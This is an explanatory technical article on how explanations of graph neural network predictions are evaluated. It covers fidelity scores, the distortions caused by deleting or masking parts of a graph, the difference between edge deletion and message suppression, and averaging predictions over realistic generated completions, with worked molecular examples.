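# Realistic completion of masked inputs in explanations of graph neural networks

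## Graph neural networks, explanation subgraphs and masked inputs

A graph neural network (GNN) takes as input a graph, which is a set of nodes joined by edges, and updates each node using messages sent along those edges. Chemists use GNNs to predict the properties of molecules, and banks use them to look for fraud. An explanation of a single prediction is usually a small piece of the input graph that an explanation method (an explainer) identifies as accounting for the output. The common test is to delete the rest of the graph and run the network on that piece alone. Realistic completion instead keeps the piece, fills in the rest with content that resembles the training graphs, and runs the network on the completed graph.

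### A molecule as a graph

Take a simplified molecule: a ring of six carbon atoms, with a nitro group (one nitrogen bonded to two oxygens) hanging off one of the carbons. Without its hydrogens it has nine nodes and nine edges, namely six ring bonds, the bond from carbon to nitrogen and two nitrogen–oxygen bonds. Suppose a trained GNN gives it a probability of 0.92 of being mutagenic, that is, of causing mutations in bacteria. (The probabilities for this molecule are invented for illustration.)

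The network's input consists of a feature matrix $X$ and an adjacency matrix $A$. $X$ has one row per atom, which in this case records the atom's element. $A$ has nine rows and nine columns, with $A_{ij}=1$ if atoms $i$ and $j$ share a bond and 0 otherwise. Each bond appears twice, so $A$ contains 18 ones and 63 zeros. The zeros also carry information, because each one records that two atoms do not share a bond.

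Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, brought at least eight earlier models under one scheme, which has become the standard description. Every node $i$ has a vector $h_i$. In each round it adds up messages from its neighbours $j$ and then updates itself:

$$h_i^{\text{new}}=U\Big(h_i,\;\sum_{j\,\sim\,i} M\big(h_i,\,h_j,\,b_{ij}\big)\Big)$$

Here $j\sim i$ means that $j$ shares a bond with $i$, $b_{ij}$ describes that bond, and the message function $M$ and the update function $U$ are learned. In a simple example, carbon is coded as (1,0,0), nitrogen as (0,1,0) and oxygen as (0,0,1), each message is the neighbour's vector, and the update is addition. The nitrogen in a nitro group attached to a ring is bonded to one carbon and two oxygens, so its summed message is (1,0,2) and its new vector is (1,1,2). If the bond to the ring is cut, its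 new vector is (0,1,2) instead. Deleting the surroundings of a nitro group therefore changes how the network represents the group.

*DGL-LifeSci* (2021), a paper on a software toolkit for molecular GNNs, notes that after $k$ rounds a node has information from everything within $k$ steps. A readout function then combines all the node vectors into one output for the graph, $\hat y = R(h_1,\dots,h_n)$. $R$ must give the same output whatever the order of the atoms, as a sum does. For a classifier, the last step turns this output into class probabilities, such as the 0.92 for "mutagenic" in the example.

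### Explainers that learn a mask

A chemist would suspect the nitro group. *Deconfounding to Explanation Evaluation in Graph Neural Networks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) defines an explanation subgraph as a set of edges and their endpoints. Under this definition, the nitro group's subgraph consists of the two nitrogen–oxygen bonds and the three atoms they connect. The complement is the rest of the input graph, which consists of the ring and the bond between the ring and the nitrogen.

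A graph with nine edges has 512 possible edge subsets, and one with $M$ edges has $2^M$, so an explainer can try them all only on small graphs. Most explainers relax the problem by giving each edge a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusting the weights by gradient descent. *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile* (2024) gives the common form of the loss as a prediction term, computed on the masked graph, plus a constraint on the mask; the explainer then keeps the $k$ edges with the highest weights.

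GNNExplainer, which Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, introduced as the first general method for GNNs, learns a separate mask for every prediction. With $M$ now standing for a matrix of free parameters and $\sigma$ for the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, the objective is in essence

$$\min_M\; -\log P\big(y\mid A\odot\sigma(M),\,X\big)+\lambda_1\,\mathrm{size}(M)+\lambda_2\,\mathrm{entropy}(M)$$

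The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, so the mask can weaken existing bonds but cannot create new ones. The entropy term pushes weights towards 0 or 1. The size term makes the result an explanation, because without it the explainer could keep the whole graph. Suppose the size term adds 0.05 to the loss for each edge kept. If dropping a ring bond lowers the probability from 0.92 to 0.91, the prediction loss rises by about 0.01, so the explainer removes the bond. If dropping a nitrogen–oxygen bond lowers the probability to 0.60, the prediction loss rises by 0.43, so the explainer keeps it.

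Ying and colleagues derive this objective from mutual information. They look for the subgraph that leaves the least uncertainty about the prediction. Their derivation replaces an average over many subgraphs with one averaged, fractional subgraph. They acknowledge that this step assumes convexity, which neural networks do not satisfy, but argue that the optimisation tends to find good explanations anyway.

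PGExplainer, from Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, replaces the separate masks with one small network that serves all graphs. For each edge it takes the final GNN vectors of the two endpoints and returns a score $\omega_{ij}$, which sets the probability of keeping that edge. Training draws a soft edge weight

$$\hat e_{ij}=\sigma\big((\log\epsilon-\log(1-\epsilon)+\omega_{ij})/\tau\big)$$

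with $\epsilon$ a uniform random number between 0 and 1. As the temperature $\tau$ falls towards zero, the weight approaches a yes-or-no draw, while at higher temperatures gradients can still flow through it. The loss again compares the GNN's prediction on the sampled graph with its original prediction, and again penalises size. Since a new graph needs no fresh optimisation, Luo and colleagues measured speed-ups of up to 108 times over GNNExplainer.

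Both explainers depend on the GNN's output for altered graphs at every step of their training. The GNN's own training data contains no molecule with a bond at 0.4 strength and no nitro group without a molecule around it. Any error in the GNN's output on such inputs can affect which explanation is chosen, before anyone evaluates it.

### Fidelity

The most common removal-based scores go by the name of fidelity. Write $f(G)_y$ for the probability that the GNN gives to class $y$ on graph $G$, $G_i^{m_i}$ for the $i$-th graph reduced to its explanation, and $G_i^{1-m_i}$ for the same graph with the explanation taken out. The survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020) defines

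$$\mathrm{Fid}_+=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\big(f(G_i)_{y_i}-f(G_i^{1-m_i})_{y_i}\big),\qquad \mathrm{Fid}_-=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\big(f(G_i)_{y_i}-f(G_i^{m_i})_{y_i}\big)$$

Fidelity plus should be high because removing the important parts of the input should worsen the prediction. Those parts should also be enough to support the prediction on their own, so fidelity minus should be low. The calculation below uses the nitro molecule and a second invented one.

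| | Full graph | Explanation removed | Explanation alone | Drop on removal | Drop when alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitro molecule | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| Second molecule | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Mean | | | | 0.36 (fidelity plus) | 0.26 (fidelity minus) |

A coarser version measures changes in accuracy instead of probability. If both molecules are in fact mutagenic and the cut-off is 0.5, removal flips only the first prediction and isolation flips only the second, so both scores are 0.5.

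The second molecule's 0.35 could mean that the explanation leaves out something the GNN relies on, or that the GNN responds badly to a fragment unlike any molecule it was trained on. Fidelity minus does not distinguish between these cases. In *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023) argue that the second is common enough to make the score unreliable.

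Fidelity also depends on the size of the explanation, since an explainer that returns the whole graph gets a perfect fidelity minus of zero. The survey therefore recommends comparing methods at equal sparsity, the fraction of the graph that the explanation leaves out (7/9, or 0.78, for the nitro group). Even at equal sparsity, fidelity minus and fidelity plus can disagree sharply. In the survey's benchmark on BA-2motifs, a synthetic dataset whose two classes differ in one small pattern, PGExplainer had the best fidelity minus at a sparsity of 0.7, with 0.023, but its fidelity plus was 0.113, far below the 0.490 of edges picked at random.

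Conventions for fidelity also differ between papers, so a fidelity figure means little without its formula. *GInX-Eval* (2023) uses the absolute change in the true label's probability, so a rise counts the same as a fall. *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) partly swaps the descriptions of fidelity plus and fidelity minus.

### The variational graph auto-encoder

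Several completion methods build on one generative model, the variational graph auto-encoder (VGAE) of Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Variational Graph Auto-Encoders*. It has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder is itself a GNN. For each node $i$ it outputs a mean $\mu_i$ and a spread $\sigma_i$, and the model draws the node's vector $z_i$ from the Gaussian distribution they define. The decoder turns pairs of vectors into edge probabilities:

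$$p(A_{ij}=1\mid z_i,z_j)=\sigma(z_i^\top z_j)$$

Nodes whose vectors point the same way probably share an edge. For (1, 1) and (1, 0.5) the inner product is 1.5 and the edge probability 0.82; for (1, 1) and (−1, 0.5) they are −0.5 and 0.38. Training minimises

$$-\mathbb{E}_{q(Z\mid X,A)}\big[\log p(A\mid Z)\big]+\mathrm{KL}\big(q(Z\mid X,A)\,\|\,p(Z)\big)$$

The first term is the reconstruction loss, which is small when the decoder gives high probability to existing edges and low probability to absent ones. The second, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the encoder's distributions are from a standard Gaussian $p(Z)$. Minimizing it keeps the vectors close to that Gaussian, so new vectors drawn from $p(Z)$ may also decode into sensible graphs.

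Kipf and Welling tested the variational graph autoencoder on recovering hidden links in citation networks, not on generating whole graphs. On Cora, a network of scientific papers, it ranked a hidden link above a non-link about 91% of the time. They also noted that the inner product pushes vectors away from zero while the Gaussian prior pulls them back. A further concern for molecules is that the decoder draws each edge separately once the vectors are fixed, and nothing in the formula prevents a carbon atom from having six bonds.

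In completion, the decoder of a VGAE generates the part of the graph that surrounds the explanation, but it can also generate the explanation itself. *Generative Explanations for Graph Neural Network* (Chen, Amara and colleagues, 2023) reviews explainers that use the decoder in this second way.

### Datasets

Tests of explainers need graphs for which somebody knows the right answer, and a handful of datasets recur.

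BA-2motifs comes from Luo and colleagues. Each graph is a Barabási–Albert (BA) graph, a random network in which new nodes are more likely to link to well-connected ones, with either a five-node "house" or a five-node cycle attached. The attached pattern, or motif, determines the class and serves as the ground-truth explanation. The paper gives the number of graphs as 800 in its text and 1,000 in its table. Wu and colleagues use TR3, which has 3,000 graphs with tree-shaped bases and three motifs (house, cycle and crane).

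The main molecular benchmark contains 4,337 molecules labelled for their mutagenic effect on the bacterium *Salmonella typhimurium*. Ying and colleagues call it MUTAG, which is also the name of an older set of only 188 compounds. Others call it Mutagenicity. In *Generating In-Distribution Proxy Graphs for Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) contrast the two edges of a nitro group with molecules that usually have "hundreds of edges". The totals reported by Luo and colleagues imply smaller molecules, with about 30 atoms and 31 bonds each if the data list every bond in both directions. Even at that size, keeping only the two edges of a nitro group removes nearly all of the bonds.

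The ground truth here is a matter of judgement. Ying and colleagues credited GNNExplainer with finding carbon rings as well as nitro (NO2) and amino (NH2) groups. Luo and colleagues observed that the rings occur in both classes and accepted only the two chemical groups. An explainer that highlights the ring is therefore correct only by the first standard. The Benzene dataset avoids this dispute because its label is whether a molecule contains a benzene ring.

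MNIST superpixels turns 70,000 images of handwritten digits into graphs of 75 nodes each, where a node is a patch of similar pixels. The patches that make up the digit serve as the reference explanation.

In all of these, the reference comes from how the data arose or from human knowledge, but a GNN may have learned to predict the right label some other way. Wu and colleagues concede that such references may not match the model's decision process. Agreement with the reference is therefore evidence of faithfulness only to the extent that the GNN uses the motif.

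### Yardsticks

ROC-AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) compares an explainer's edge scores with the ground-truth edges. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen ground-truth edge scores higher than a randomly chosen other edge, with ties counting half. In the nitro molecule, the two nitrogen–oxygen bonds are the ground-truth edges, and pairing each with the seven other bonds gives 14 pairs. If the nitrogen–oxygen bonds score 0.9 and 0.6, the carbon–nitrogen bond 0.7 and the ring bonds all below 0.5, one pair is in the wrong order and the AUC is 13/14, or 0.93. An AUC of 0.5 is chance level. Computing the AUC does not require running the GNN on a remnant, though the explainer may have done so to produce its scores.

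Rank correlation, usually Spearman's, measures how closely two rankings agree. For $n$ items without ties it is $1-6\sum d_i^2/(n(n^2-1))$, where $d_i$ is the difference between an item's two ranks. Identical orders give 1 and reversed orders give −1. Swapping one neighbouring pair among six explainers gives 0.943. Researchers use it to test whether a new evaluation score ranks explainers, or deliberately damaged explanations, in the same order as the ground truth. The desired sign depends on the reference measure. Zheng and colleagues correlate fidelity with edit distance, the number of edge changes between an explanation and the true motif, so a good fidelity plus measure should give a correlation near −1.

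Neither yardstick says whether a filled-in graph looks real. For that, papers turn to the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two sets of graphs. Each graph is first reduced to a statistic such as its distribution of node degrees (how many edges each node has), and a kernel $k$ scores how similar two such statistics are. With $x,x'$ drawn from one set and $y,y'$ from the other,

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}\,k(x,x')+\mathbb{E}\,k(y,y')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x,y)$$

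The value is small when the graphs in each set resemble those in the other set as much as they resemble each other. It reflects only the chosen statistic, so generated molecules can match real ones in node degree and still be chemically impossible.

### What deletion puts in the gap

An adjacency matrix has no symbol for "unknown", so deleting the complement by writing zeros where the ring used to be specifies that those bonds do not exist. Filling the space with a different ring, a carbon chain or the remains of another molecule from the dataset would be just as definite a statement about the molecule. Each option would give the nitrogen atom different neighbours and could change the GNN's prediction for the whole graph. An evaluator who wants to know what the nitro group contributes therefore has to choose what to put in place of the complement.

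## What goes wrong when the rest of the graph is deleted

Most explainers and most fidelity scores delete the complement without replacing it, which can distort the GNN's output in three ways. First, the remnant lacks content that every training graph had. Second, explainers often give edges fractional weights while searching for the remnant, although the GNN learned only from edges that were present or absent. Third, the way an edge is removed can change the network's internal messages in ways that have little to do with what the edge contributed.

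### Missing content

Wu and colleagues give an example from TR3, a dataset of tree-shaped graphs with a house, cycle or crane attached. Their GNN correctly classified one graph as "house", but assigned that class a probability of only 0.21 when given the house motif alone. It assigned a probability of 0.70 when given a different subgraph of the same graph, with less of the information that identifies a house. A removal-based score would therefore rank the worse explanation far above the correct one.

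The figures for whole datasets point the same way:

| | Full graphs | Ground-truth subgraphs alone |
|---|---|---|
| TR3 | 0.958 | 0.438 |
| MNIST superpixels | 0.982 | 0.408 |

Wu and colleagues call these figures importance scores, a term they use elsewhere in the paper for the GNN's output for the class in question. But their appendix gives 0.958 and 0.982 as the accuracies of the two classifiers, so the table probably shows the share of graphs classified correctly rather than a mean probability. If so, the GNN classifies 44% of bare motifs correctly on TR3, where chance is about 33%, and 41% of bare digits correctly on MNIST superpixels, where chance is 10%. Both accuracies are far lower than on full graphs, and the one for motifs is much closer to chance.

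Wu and colleagues also found a pattern in the GNN's mistakes on TR3, where it assigned many different subgraphs to the class "cycle". In three further cases they varied how many of the motif's edges the subgraph contained, and the probability of the correct class stayed at 100% in one case and at 0% in the other two. The 100% is as uninformative as the 0%, because if "cycle" is the GNN's default output for sparse fragments, any fragment of a cycle graph gets a perfect score, whichever edges the explainer chose.

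*MixupExplainer* (2023) argues that a label-relevant subgraph on its own is a new kind of input, because the GNN was trained on graphs that also contain structure irrelevant to the label. That structure still affects the computation, since it determines how many neighbours each node has and how many node vectors the readout combines. In molecules it also keeps the graph chemically valid, and Wu and colleagues point out that simply removing atoms or bonds produces molecules that could never occur in the training set. They saw a similar effect with a negative film review turned into a graph of words, where an explanation that picked out "weak" and the link from "n't" to "funny" scored only 0.385 on its own, possibly because the remaining pieces were sparse or disconnected.

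The shift can be measured without using any predictions. Chen and colleagues found that even ground-truth explanations are usually far from the original graphs, as measured by MMD. Zheng and colleagues saw clear shifts both in the explanation subgraphs and in what was left after removing them, so the problem can affect fidelity plus as well as fidelity minus.

Missing content can also create a spurious effect. A counterfactual explanation is a small change to the graph that changes the model's prediction. *Beyond Edge Deletion* (2026) describes how CF-GNNExplainer, which looks for such changes by deleting edges, can flip the prediction without producing any evidence for the new class. In a task with trees and cycles, the paper mapped graphs by their structure and features. The counterfactuals from several explainers still lay among the trees, even though the GNN classified them as cycles.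 The paper's own method, XPlore, reduced this effect but did not eliminate it.

A low score for the reference motif does not prove a distribution shift, however, because the GNN may rely on something else. In *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations*, Himmelhuber, Joblin and colleagues (2021) examined BA-Shapes, a single large graph with 80 houses attached to a random base, where the task is to predict each node's role. For one of the two "shoulder" nodes, the house alone gave the right prediction in nearly all cases, but so did just the square or just the triangle inside it. So isolating a motif does not always harm the prediction, and the GNN did not need the whole house. In the TR3 example, the 0.21 could in principle mean that the GNN relies on how the house joins the tree. The probabilities stuck at 0% and 100% are harder to explain that way, and a default output for sparse inputs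 explains them better.

### Fractional edges

If a soft mask (one with fractional weights) gives the bond between the nitrogen and the ring in the nitro molecule a weight of 0.4, the nitrogen's vector after one round is (0.4,1,2). The vector would be (1,1,2) for an attached nitrogen and (0,1,2) for a detached one, and no training molecule could have produced (0.4,1,2). The survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* calls this the "introduced evidence" problem, because the mask adds something new to the input.

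In *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) trained a graph convolutional network (GCN) on the unweighted graphs of BA-2motifs. A GCN is a GNN that scales each message according to how many neighbours the two nodes have. They then measured its accuracy while varying the weights of the motif edges and the base edges separately. Accuracy stayed high only while both weights were close to 1. The GCN had classified one graph correctly but misclassified it when the motif edges had a weight of 0.9 and the base edges 0.3.

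A successful explainer would produce those weights as it approached the right answer. The size penalty pushes most weights towards zero, so the explainer's inputs resemble the training graphs less as the explanation gets smaller.

On the large mutagenicity dataset, by contrast, Chen, Ni and colleagues found that the GCN could remain accurate even with low weights on the explanation edges and high weights on all other edges. They suggest that the GCN exploits spurious background structure. If so, the reference explanation is wrong for that GCN, and cleaner masking would not correct it.

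According to the survey, GNNExplainer cannot avoid introduced evidence because its masks stay fractional despite the entropy term, while the nearly binary masks that PGExplainer samples "largely alleviate" the problem. The results of Chen, Ni and colleagues give some reason to doubt this. When they ran explainers on a substitute GCN trained to tolerate weighted edges, PGExplainer's AUC on the mutagenicity data rose from 0.533 to 0.774, while GNNExplainer's rose only from 0.707 to 0.720. PGExplainer also gained more on BA-2motifs (0.086 against 0.013). The results varied widely between training runs, with standard deviations of up to 0.33 for PGExplainer, but they do not suggest that PGExplainer had less to gain than GNNExplainer.

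Some architectures cannot use fractional edges. The graph isomorphism network (GIN) adds up the vectors of a node's neighbours without weighting them. *Explainability in subgraphs-enhanced Graph Neural Networks* (2022) notes that the original GIN layer treats edges as either present or absent, so its output does not depend on the mask weights. To get a signal from a soft mask, an explainer has to add a multiplication that the GIN did not perform during training. The paper instead rounds the weights to 0 or 1 before running the network.

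Rounding at the end of the search brings a further error. Qu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *RISE*, point out that a cut-off may keep an edge with a weight of 0.70 and drop one with 0.68. Writing $G_{\text{soft}}$ for the weighted graph that the explainer optimised and $G_{\text{hard}}$ for the subgraph it finally returns, their bound amounts to

$$\mathcal L\big(y,f(G_{\text{hard}})\big)\;\le\;\mathcal L\big(y,f(G_{\text{soft}})\big)+\mathcal L\big(f(G_{\text{soft}}),f(G_{\text{hard}})\big)$$

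For a loss that measures absolute distance, this is the triangle inequality. The explainer minimises only the first term on the right. Suppose the nitro molecule's original probability is 0.92, the soft-masked graph gives 0.90 and the rounded subgraph gives 0.60. The explainer's loss is only 0.02, but the subgraph it returns gives a probability 0.32 below the original. Qu and colleagues worry most about three-dimensional molecular models, which link every pair of atoms within a certain distance and so have many more edges over which small discrepancies can add up.

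In practice the second term can be large. On BA-Shapes, Himmelhuber and colleagues found that reducing the mask to a final subgraph changed the predicted label for 19% of GNNExplainer's explanations, 18% of PGExplainer's and 39% of CF-GNNExplainer's. For nodes at the top of a house, with GNNExplainer set to keep six edges, the figure was 66%. These flips combine the rounding error with the effect of missing content, since the cut-off also deletes edges. Some newer methods check the rounded result as they go. *RACE* (2026), for instance, deletes edges in batches and runs the GNN on the actual graph after each batch. This removes the rounding error, but the GNN still runs on graphs with missing pieces.

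### Messages that shrink

Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *NICE*, tested whether masking itself causes a shift, even when the explanation is correct. They used the ground-truth explanation instead of an explainer's output, giving its edges a weight of 1 and all other edges a weight of 0. The GNN's internal representation of the masked graph still differed clearly from that of the original.

They attribute the difference to the size of the messages. Let $m_e$ be the message along edge $e$ in a given layer. Its share of the layer's total squared length is

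$$\eta_e=\frac{\lVert m_e\rVert^2}{\sum_a \lVert m_a\rVert^2}$$

Masking multiplies each message by a weight $\rho_e$ between 0 and 1. If $S$ is the mean squared length of the messages before masking and $S_{\text{mask}}$ the mean afterwards, then

$$\frac{S_{\text{mask}}}{S}\;\le\;1-\sum_e(1-\rho_e^2)\,\eta_e$$

If an edge that carries 20% of the total is given a weight of 0.5, the ratio is at most $1-0.75\times0.2=0.85$. If the edge has the same share in each of three layers, the product of the three ratios is at most about 0.61. With a weight of 0, these limits are 0.80 and 0.51. In the nitro molecule, if all messages were equally long, keeping only the two nitrogen–oxygen bonds would leave 2/9 (about 22%) of the scale in the first layer. Luo, Yin and colleagues call the cumulative effect scale drift.

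The bound nearly restates the definition of $S_{\text{mask}}$, which averages over all the original edges, including the silenced ones, and so must fall whenever a mask weakens a message. An average over only the surviving messages would not change in the first layer of the oracle experiment. The proof also holds the vectors entering each layer fixed, so it does not establish that the losses multiply in this way during a real run of the network. The measurements are stronger evidence, because in both GCNs and GINs the gap in message size appeared in the first layer and then persisted or widened.

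To test whether the shrinkage distorts predictions, Luo, Yin and colleagues replaced each masked message with a random vector of the same length instead of zero, which destroys the content but keeps the scale. They tested both replacements on GINs, once keeping the true explanation and once keeping an equal number of random bonds. The table gives the average loss in the log-probability of the original class. A loss of 0.57 means that the probability fell to about 57% of its earlier value.

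| Task | True bonds kept, rest zeroed | True bonds kept, rest noise | Random bonds kept, rest zeroed | Random bonds kept, rest noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than four rings | 0.57 | 0.02 | 0.59 | 0.04 |
| A ring of more than six atoms | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| Benzene | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Mutagenicity | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| Alkane and carbonyl | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
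| Fluoride and carbonyl | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.19 |

Keeping the scale fixed helps a lot on the two ring tasks, but on the others it barely helps and sometimes makes things worse. The paper's headline result, a 78.8% reduction in lost prediction, comes from the two ring tasks alone.

Even that result has another possible interpretation. With noise in the gaps, random bonds preserved the prediction of the GIN that detects more than four rings almost as well as the true bonds did (0.04 against 0.02). A network that counts rings may use the overall size of its messages as evidence of how many there are. Zeroing messages would then remove evidence the GIN uses, and noise of the right size would restore it whichever bonds the explanation contained.

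The zeroed columns also reproduce the TR3 finding on molecules. For benzene and mutagenicity, keeping the true motif preserved the prediction less well than keeping the same number of bonds at random, so a removal-based score would rank the random explanation above the true motif.

### Deleting an edge or silencing its message

In *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026) work out when deleting an edge differs from setting its message to zero. Structural deletion takes the edge out of the graph, so the GNN recomputes everything that depends on the edges, such as node degrees and attention weights. Message suppression leaves the graph as it is and blocks only the message passed along the edge.

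Their illustration is a node with three neighbours, $a$, $b$ and $c$, in a layer that divides each incoming message by the number of neighbours. Removing the edges from $a$ and $b$ leaves only the message from $c$. After structural deletion the node has one neighbour, so that message has a coefficient of 1. After suppression the node still counts three neighbours, and the coefficient stays at 1/3. With messages of 3, 6 and 9 (numbers chosen here for illustration), the results are:

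| | Calculation | Node receives |
|---|---|---|
| Intact graph | (3 + 6 + 9)/3 | 6 |
| Structural deletion | 9/1 | 9 |
| Message suppression | 9/3 | 3 |

Both operations remove the same two edges, but one raises the node's input and the other lowers it. The gap of 6 comes entirely from the surviving message, whose coefficient differs by 2/3. Di Mauro and colleagues prove that in the first layer of any GNN that sums its weighted messages, the difference is the sum of the surviving messages, each multiplied by the change in its coefficient.

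They also prove that the two operations give identical outputs if adding a zero message never changes the total and no coefficient depends on which other edges exist. A GIN meets both conditions, but a GCN fails the second because its coefficients depend on node degrees. GATv2 also fails the second, because it divides a fixed amount of attention among each node's neighbours, so removing one neighbour increases the shares of the others.

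On a GIN, masking edges with zeros and ones is exactly the same as deleting them, which limits what the oracle experiment can show. The shift that Luo, Yin and colleagues found in that experiment is therefore the missing-content problem, measured inside the network instead of at its output. Masking is a separate source of error on a GIN only when the mask weights are fractional. On other architectures, it is also a separate source when suppressing an edge has a different effect from deleting it.

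To test whether the distinction between deletion and suppression affects the evaluation of explanations, Di Mauro and colleagues ranked the edges for each prediction in two ways. Both rankings used integrated gradients, which gradually opens a gate on every edge from 0 to 1 and adds up each gate's effect on the output. Placing the gate before the GNN computes degrees or attention gives a ranking based on deletion, and placing it afterwards gives one based on suppression. They then removed up to half of the edges, starting from the top of each ranking, both by deletion and by suppression, and measured how far the score of the predicted class fell.

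Eleven combinations of a dataset with a GCN or GATv2 were usable. In 10 of them, each ranking did better relative to the other when scored with the operation used to build it, and in nine this changed which ranking won. On the mutagenicity data with a GCN, for example, the deletion ranking was ahead by 0.892 when the test deleted edges, but the suppression ranking was ahead by 0.222 when the test suppressed messages. On the nine GIN combinations, the two operations agreed to within 0.00001, as the theory requires.

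The exception was BA-2motifs with a GCN, where the effect had no clear direction. It became clearly positive when the experiment treated the two directions of each edge as a single unit. Evidence for attention networks is limited because only three of the eleven combinations used GATv2, all of them molecular.

Deleting edges and suppressing messages can easily get mixed up. The version of GNNExplainer in PyTorch Geometric, a widely used software library, applies its mask after normalisation and so trains on suppressed messages. An evaluator may then score the result by deleting edges. When Di Mauro and colleagues held GNNExplainer's ranking fixed and changed only the scoring operation, the score differed measurably in seven of the eleven combinations. They do not call either operation correct. Deletion suits questions about the relation between two nodes, but it can produce implausible graphs.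 Suppression suits questions about the signal that passes between them, but it can produce internal computations that never occurred in training.

### What a completion can repair

An evaluator could keep the nitro group, attach a plausible ring and give the result to the unmodified GNN as an ordinary graph, with every bond at full weight. The GNN would then pass about as many messages as in any other molecule and compute degrees and attention in the usual way. In the three-neighbour example, attaching two new neighbours restores the coefficient of 1/3, although the node now also receives their messages.

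A sufficiently realistic completion would correct all of these errors when a finished explanation is scored, but existing generators correct them only partly. Wu and colleagues' generator raised the score of the ground-truth subgraphs from 0.438 to 0.603 on TR3 and from 0.408 to 0.552 on MNIST superpixels, still far below the full graphs' scores of 0.958 and 0.982.

Some explainers use completions during their own training but still put soft weights on the edges. MixupExplainer surrounds the explanation with part of another graph, and ProxyExplainer, the method of Chen and colleagues, generates the surroundings. Chen, Ni and colleagues ran both with their weight-tolerant substitute network in place of the original. Across five datasets and two architectures, the AUC rose in 17 of 20 comparisons; for ProxyExplainer on BA-2motifs with a GCN, it went from 0.729 to 0.812. Many of the gains were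 smaller than the variation between runs, and the substitute differs slightly from the original (with GCNs, the two agreed on 80% to 94% of test graphs, depending on the dataset). Still, the results suggest that completion had left some of the soft-mask error in place.

The mechanism would lead us to expect this, because putting a realistic ring next to a nitrogen–oxygen bond with a weight of 0.4 does not make the bond any more realistic. The bond's message still has only 16% of its normal squared length, and in a GCN the result still depends on whether the weight is applied before or after the network computes degrees. Removing this error requires either an explanation made of whole edges or a GNN that can handle fractional ones.

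## Averaging the prediction over plausible completions

An evaluator can try many replacements for everything around the nitro group, using each about as often as it accompanies a nitro group in real molecules, and average the GNN's outputs. Much of the work on this idea concerns images, tables and text, for which good generative models were easier to obtain. The same estimator applies to graphs and has several of the same problems there.

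### The estimator

Let $S$ be the part of the input to keep and $\bar S$ the rest. The score of $S$ is the expected output when the rest follows its distribution given $S$:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\;\big|\;X_S=x_S\big]$$

Here $f$ is the model's probability for the class being explained, $x_S$ is the kept content and $X_{\bar S}$ is the random content that fills the gap. Fidelity minus measures how well the explanation does by itself, so $S$ is the explanation subgraph. Fidelity plus measures the effect of removing the explanation, so $S$ is the complement and the average runs over replacements for the explanation.

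Covert (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, brought 26 explanation methods into one framework, in which the way a method removes features is one of three defining choices. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give formulas for the main options:

| | Score of the kept part | What fills the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | $f(x_S,x'_{\bar S})$ | The same reference content every time, such as zeros |
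| Marginal average | $\mathbb{E}_{X'}\big[f(x_S,X'_{\bar S})\big]$ | Content from random examples, whatever $S$ is |
| Conditional average | $\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\mid X_S=x_S\big]$ | Content that occurs together with $S$ |

Deleting the complement is the same as using a fixed baseline of zeros. The two averages agree in general only if the features are independent, and the parts of a molecule are not.

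Suppose that every functional group sits on either a ring or a chain. Rings make up 40% of the surroundings in the whole dataset, but 80% of those attached to nitro groups. The GNN gives a probability of 0.92 for a nitro group on a ring and 0.70 for one on a chain. The marginal average is then $0.4\times0.92+0.6\times0.70=0.79$, and the conditional average is $0.8\times0.92+0.2\times0.70=0.88$. (These numbers are invented, like the earlier ones for this molecule.)

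In this example, both kinds of surroundings fit the nitro group, so only the weights differ. In practice, marginal draws also produce combinations that never occur in real data. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a handwritten digit. Keeping some of its pixels and taking the rest from random digits produces images that don't look like any digit.

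### Monte Carlo error

Nobody can compute the conditional average exactly for a realistic graph or image. A generative model supplies $K$ completions $\tilde x^{(1)},\dots,\tilde x^{(K)}$ instead, and the estimate is their mean output:

$$\hat v(S)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K f\big(x_S,\tilde x^{(k)}_{\bar S}\big),\qquad \text{standard error}=\frac{s}{\sqrt K}$$

where $s$ is the sample standard deviation of the outputs. Say that five completions of the nitro group, with more varied surroundings than before, give 0.91, 0.84, 0.95, 0.62 and 0.88. Their mean is 0.84. The squared deviations add up to 0.067, and dividing by four gives a variance of 0.0168, so $s$ is 0.129 and the standard error is $0.129/\sqrt5=0.058$. A 95% interval based on Student's t distribution runs from 0.68 to 1.00.

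Five draws are therefore too few for most comparisons. If a rival explanation scored 0.76 with the same standard error, the difference of 0.08 would be about one standard error of the difference. Reducing each score's standard error to 0.01 would take about 170 completions. An explainer that computes the score at every step of a search would have to generate that many completions each time or accept noise.

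The standard error measures only the randomness of the draws. If the generator attaches too many rings, more draws bring the estimate closer to a wrong value.

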